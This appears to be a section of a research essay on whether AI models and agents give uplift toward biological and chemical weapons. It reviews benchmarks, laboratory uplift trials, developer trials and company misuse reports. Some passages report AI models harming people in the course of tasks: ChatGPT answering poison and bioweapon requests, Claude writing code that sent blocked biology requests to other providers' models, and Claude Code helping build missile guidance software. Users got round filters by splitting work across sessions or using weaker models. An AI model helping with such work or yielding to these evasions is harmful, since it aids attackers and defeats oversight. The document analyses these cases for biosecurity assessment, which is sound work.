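An agent can look for some of the missing details itself. SecureBio's assessment of ChatGPT agent included ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough search of the scientific literature. OpenAI reported that the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the agent's advantage on a random set would probably be smaller.

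Agent tasks can also test work that written questions cannot. Biologists use specialised software to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones, and operating it normally takes training. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested seven leading models to see whether agents might reduce the need for that training.

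Many of the seven models scored at or near 80 per cent when asked which software suited a particular function. All of them, even those that refused almost nothing, did worse when the question described a realistic design problem and left them to work out what was needed.

In two case studies, the agents then had to run the software on simple tasks. Most succeeded sometimes but not consistently, and many failures came from agents mishandling data or making mistakes when working unsupervised. Adding more biological detail to the request did not reliably help. Lee, Worland and colleagues infer that even an expert might find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. The leading closed models often refused, or their providers' filters blocked them, especially on the riskier tasks.

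These were early steps in using the software, and RAND calls for more targeted tests of design ability. The results are reasonable evidence that agents make such software easier for non-experts to start using, but they don't show that an agent could produce a working design.

In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI model using the scientific papers that describe it. The safeguards-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent across the tasks, sometimes beating the published baseline. This is much harder than choosing a program from a list, but all the work is done on a computer, where the agent can check its progress quickly and try again.

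The same variant scored 69.8 per cent on the agentic biosecurity test whose tasks an early GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing. The missing refusals would have mattered less if the model had scored badly. But the score may overstate the danger. Anthropic plans to retire a related SecureBio test because the company increasingly doubts that good results mean the model's designs would work biologically. Computers can grade a design in seconds, but confirming that it functions requires laboratory work.

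### Beginners with a model and a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models helped beginners with biology problems done on a computer ("in silico"). The study used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were each assigned either models or only the internet for longer coding and agent tasks.

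The beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards of the time.

The models already did well on these benchmarks, so a person could improve a great deal by copying their answers, which makes this large effect less surprising. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, because the beginners either failed to get the models' best answers or overruled them. An agent that needs less direction might therefore produce more uplift than a chat model with the same knowledge, though this study did not compare the two.

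### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team, mainly from the research group Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the providers' safety classifiers, so the classifiers did not limit the help people received.

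Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more favorable one later. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

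The main measure was completion of three core tasks:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure was far from statistically significant, and no single task showed a significant difference among all 153 participants. The difference on the cell-growing task came close to significance (*p* = 0.059) and was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them.

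These results are weak evidence of a benefit. The comparison limited to people who attended regularly is less reliable than the full one because random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. Getting further through a procedure could matter to someone with more than eight weeks, but they would still have to finish it to make a virus.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

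The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. Models could have slightly lowered beginners' chances of success or more than doubled them. A tenfold improvement, which some benchmark scores might lead readers to fear, looks very unlikely for these models and users.

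The trial provides only limited evidence about what an attacker could do. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials from outside or join the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker would face those obstacles, but might also be more motivated and have more time. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Their participants used chat models that are now more than a year old, and no published laboratory trial seems to have tested beginners using 2026 models or agents.

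Even a clear result would be hard to convert into a level of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that whether an outbreak happens depends on more than laboratory skill.

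### What developers have found in their own trials

Developers mostly test uplift by having people write plans, which takes days instead of months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude with its safeguards off.

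OpenAI asked the seven specialists who had tried ChatGPT agent with its safeguards off how much it would help different kinds of users. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgment. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and were most concerned about a resourceful beginner who kept trying. These were informed predictions, and nobody measured what users could do.

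*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run by Amazon, in which 527 people with limited scientific training drafted attack plans. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only public sources, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each one had been written.

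The researchers found "material uplift" for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the new version no longer exceeded the threshold. In chemistry, access to the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not their science.

The test for material uplift required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but added little to existing ones would not have met it, so "no material uplift" is compatible with some real help. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones, so good advice evidently did not always lead to a much better plan.

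The result also doesn't cover some of the people developers worry about most, because Amazon excluded anyone with a completed degree in the relevant science. Anthropic's CB-1 level, for example, includes people with undergraduate science degrees.

Anthropic has run tests with more experienced people, but very few of them. Its card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, describes five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. According to Anthropic, the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning a catastrophic attack, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists with the model did much better than three who had only the internet, though three people are too few for a firm comparison.

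A harmless exercise gave a more worrying result. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

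Every team had the model, so it's uncertain how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. But if specialists normally do much better at such work, the model made up for most of the knowledge the other participants lacked, though those participants already had doctorates in biology. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. That would explain why models seem to help experts more reliably than beginners.

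### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as knowing by touch when bread dough is ready. If making a biological weapon depends on this kind of skill, a serious barrier remains for someone who gets only text from a model, so the model's failure to refuse matters less.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They draw on the case of a lone extremist who carried out difficult chemistry, and on past attempts to write down how to produce viruses, to identify what a technical project needs to succeed. They argue that a language model can put those elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude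 that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The historical case shows that one determined person could do difficult technical work, but not how many others tried and failed. It also concerns chemistry, and work with living material can fail in other ways. The conversations with the models show at most that the instructions were correct, since no beginner followed them in a laboratory.

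The best opposing argument is based on a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory work. Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and allowed unlimited attempts, yet only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. The seven specialists who assessed ChatGPT agent also thought that beginners would still need practical skills and the judgment to spot bad advice.

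The trial also contains evidence for Brent and McKelvey's argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. If a free video can teach a manual skill, that skill is not much of a barrier to someone with an internet connection. One of the tasks that few people completed required choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Those were errors in written knowledge, which a better model might not make.

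Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit. OpenAI has a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge", with questions meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. All the models it reported on in July 2025 beat 63 per cent, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of those with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Because its answers can be put into words, the test measures know-how that specialists rarely write down, not manual skill. Models are plainly acquiring that know-how. Manual skill takes practice, which a model can shorten only by helping people to recognise and correct their mistakes.

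The evidence therefore best supports Brent and McKelvey on unwritten know-how, and their critics on manual skill and judgment. It is still unclear which of these most people fail for lack of. Researchers could investigate this with a laboratory trial that runs for longer than eight weeks and gives current models to people with some experience as well as to beginners. OpenAI's specialists expected people with some experience to gain most, but Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

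## Records of actual use

Uplift trials test volunteers on tasks that researchers choose, whereas AI companies have records of what their customers actually ask for. Two accounts of such records became public in 2026. Anthropic published case studies of scientists whose biological research had worried the company, and journalists reported that OpenAI had banned users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons.

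### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers misuse the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to conventional weapons. Five of its cases concern biology. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes that it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

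| Case | Type of concern | What the filters did | What Claude did for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making a virus more dangerous, at a military research institute | Blocked every request for help with a grant application | Later edited research documents |
| 2 | Adapting an animal virus to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones | Helped to plan studies and analyse data |
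| 3 | How viruses disable immune defences | Did not block it | Drafted a whole grant application |
| 4 | Toxins with medical and harmful uses | Mostly let it through | Helped to build a collection of toxins and design software |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly let it through | Helped with research and progress reports |

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described all five as chats that Anthropic had blocked, but Claude gave some help in every case.

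The first case began in May 2026, when the filter stopped the grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the platform soon began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code that did this. Marshall and colleagues had calculated what a person could gain by trying one model after another, which this platform did automatically.

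In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says its filters confined this work to its weakest models, and estimates that the help was mainly clerical. "Clerical" seems too mild for some of the help, which included designing studies and deciding which experiments mattered most. Still, in the company's tests, models of that generation had fallen well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

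Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as able to help beginners make known weapons, drafted the third researcher's application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Stateful monitors usually treat an account as one person, but a monitor reading this account's history would have had to separate one scientist's project from everyone else's questions.

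Anthropic says its filter worked as designed in the two toxin cases. The filter is meant to keep beginners from information about known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were specialists working on new molecules. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for their work on toxins. It concludes that a filter can't determine a specialist's intent, and that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users.

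Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic does not say how many of the rest had the "notable dual-use potential" it mentions.

### What the scientists intended

In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the first case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The company was worried by the kind of research, the institutions behind it, and users' efforts to hide their location or purpose.

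Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that none of this settles the question. He said the diseases under study already circulate and threaten public health, and that armed forces study infections to protect their own troops. He added that scientists might evade a regional block to keep their work secret, or just to get the best tools for their careers. To connect the research to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know what the scientists have published, how their institutions are affiliated and funded, and whether the country has an active programme. His point about circulating diseases applies more to the virus research than to the toxin research, but his other points apply to both.

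In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins only vaguely in quarterly progress reports. That would have hidden their identities from readers of the reports, but Anthropic could see what they were. The researcher may have been concealing something dangerous or only protecting unpublished work.

Anthropic argues that an innocent-looking conversation is weak evidence of innocence, because a sophisticated actor would make it look innocent. The scientist may not know the real purpose either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. The historical point is fair, but it also means almost nothing a scientist types could clear them. The evidence Koblentz asks for is mostly outside the chat records, and a government is more likely to have it than an AI company.

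Two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release took a graver view. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, told the New York Times that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which goes well beyond what Anthropic asserts. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are trying to use AI covertly. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to obtain the help their American and European colleagues already have.

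Nothing Anthropic has published rules out the anonymous expert's reading. The cases better support the narrower claim in Anthropic's conclusion, that scientists linked to states it distrusts are evading its controls to use Claude for dual-use research. If the scientists' work was legitimate, the bans did the same harm as over-refusal. Anthropic accepted that risk because missing a real weapons effort could be far worse.

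### OpenAI's bans

The Wall Street Journal first reported OpenAI's bans in July 2026, drawing on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. The Journal found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons.

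ChatGPT answered at least some of these requests, at a level that a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the law did not require it to. OpenAI responded that it refers requests to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

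The Journal also described pressure inside OpenAI against too many refusals. According to The Decoder's summary, executives told staff that models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release in the summer of 2025, yet the company lowered that model's risk rating in the autumn. These claims come from the newspaper's sources, not from a public document.

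If the Journal's account is right, it is good evidence that refusals failed with real users. The failure rate can't be calculated, because nobody has published how many similar requests ChatGPT refused. The period is also uncertain, since Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025 and The Decoder describes them as arriving since then. A question about poison could also come from a novelist, a frightened parent or someone planning a murder. Only the last would be a weapons case at all, and it probably wouldn't involve the mass casualties that OpenAI's High threshold is meant to address.

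Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The Journal's story is consistent with this because it came mainly from employees and outside experts, not from a disclosure by OpenAI.

### A criminal case in India

In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State and trying to extract a toxin from beans, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. A reposted Inc. article about what appears to be the same case cites an Indian Express report that officials recovered evidence from the man's ChatGPT history.

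This is weak evidence about AI because the accounts describe an accusation, not a conviction, and leave open what he asked, whether ChatGPT refused, and whether any answer helped him more than a search engine would have. A physician has more scientific training than the beginners in most uplift trials. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist and former Defense Department scientist, is among those who think AI could become much more dangerous when used by people who already have technical expertise.

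### Agents or chat

Anthropic does not say whether the scientists in the biology cases used agents or chat. The exchanges in the Journal's story, with questions and patient instructions, sound like ordinary chat. So neither record can show whether agents are easier to steer towards biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic's report gives more detail on conventional weapons cases. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

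In this case, people used agents to work on a weapon and split the work into smaller tasks. In a similar case involving malware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the user had split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer of restricted goods, whose requests for quotes and supplier lists each looked ordinary on their own.

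These cases show that decomposition is a concern outside the laboratory, but they apply only partly to biology. Coding agents are best at software, and the Yemeni group already had rocket hardware and the expertise to use it. Providers also run stricter filters for biology, and Anthropic says it only recently launched new filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Counting only the cases that companies catch

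A company can report only the misuse it notices. Suppose one company bans 300 accounts and catches 60 per cent of its misusers, while another bans 30 and catches 3 per cent. The first company has 500 misusers and the second has 1,000, despite its fewer bans. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better monitoring.

Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, and their method would work here in principle. Suppose that one monitor finds 60 misusers, a second finds 40, and 20 people appear on both lists. The second monitor found a third of the people on the first one's list. If the two work independently, it also found about a third of all misusers, so the total is about 120. Together the monitors found 80, so they missed about 40. Two monitors that read the same conversations would probably miss the same careful people, which would make the estimate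 too low. The method would also require someone to confirm which flagged users were really misusers, and in biology even a long investigation may not settle that.

The published cases also don't represent ordinary misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. OpenAI called an earlier collection of its own cases, unrelated to biology, "a limited snapshot". Anthropic's cases involve scientists at institutions, while OpenAI's mostly involve questions about poison. This difference may reflect what each company looked for and what became public, so it is not a basis for comparing the safety of their models.

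The records are also a poor guide to uplift, because nobody knows what these users would have achieved without the model. An established laboratory could presumably have written its own grant application, so Claude may only have saved it time. Pearl gives an example from outside biology, in which members of the armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised, and used them in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them too.

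Companies have made a similar argument about transcripts of experts testing their models. According to Futurism, Alex Sanderford, who leads trust and safety enforcement at Anthropic, told the New York Times that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. Sanderford was responding to tests rather than records of real use, but the distinction also applies to the ChatGPT exchanges.

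Outsiders cannot check most of this because the companies keep the conversations private. Anthropic and OpenAI also both have a commercial interest in what they publish. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its report, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The report also recommends vetted access, which Anthropic already offers.

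Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He criticized the US government for having no policy that requires developers to assess their models for such risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that companies are left to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. No US law required Anthropic to publish its cases, and a company that kept similar cases private would appear to have no problem.
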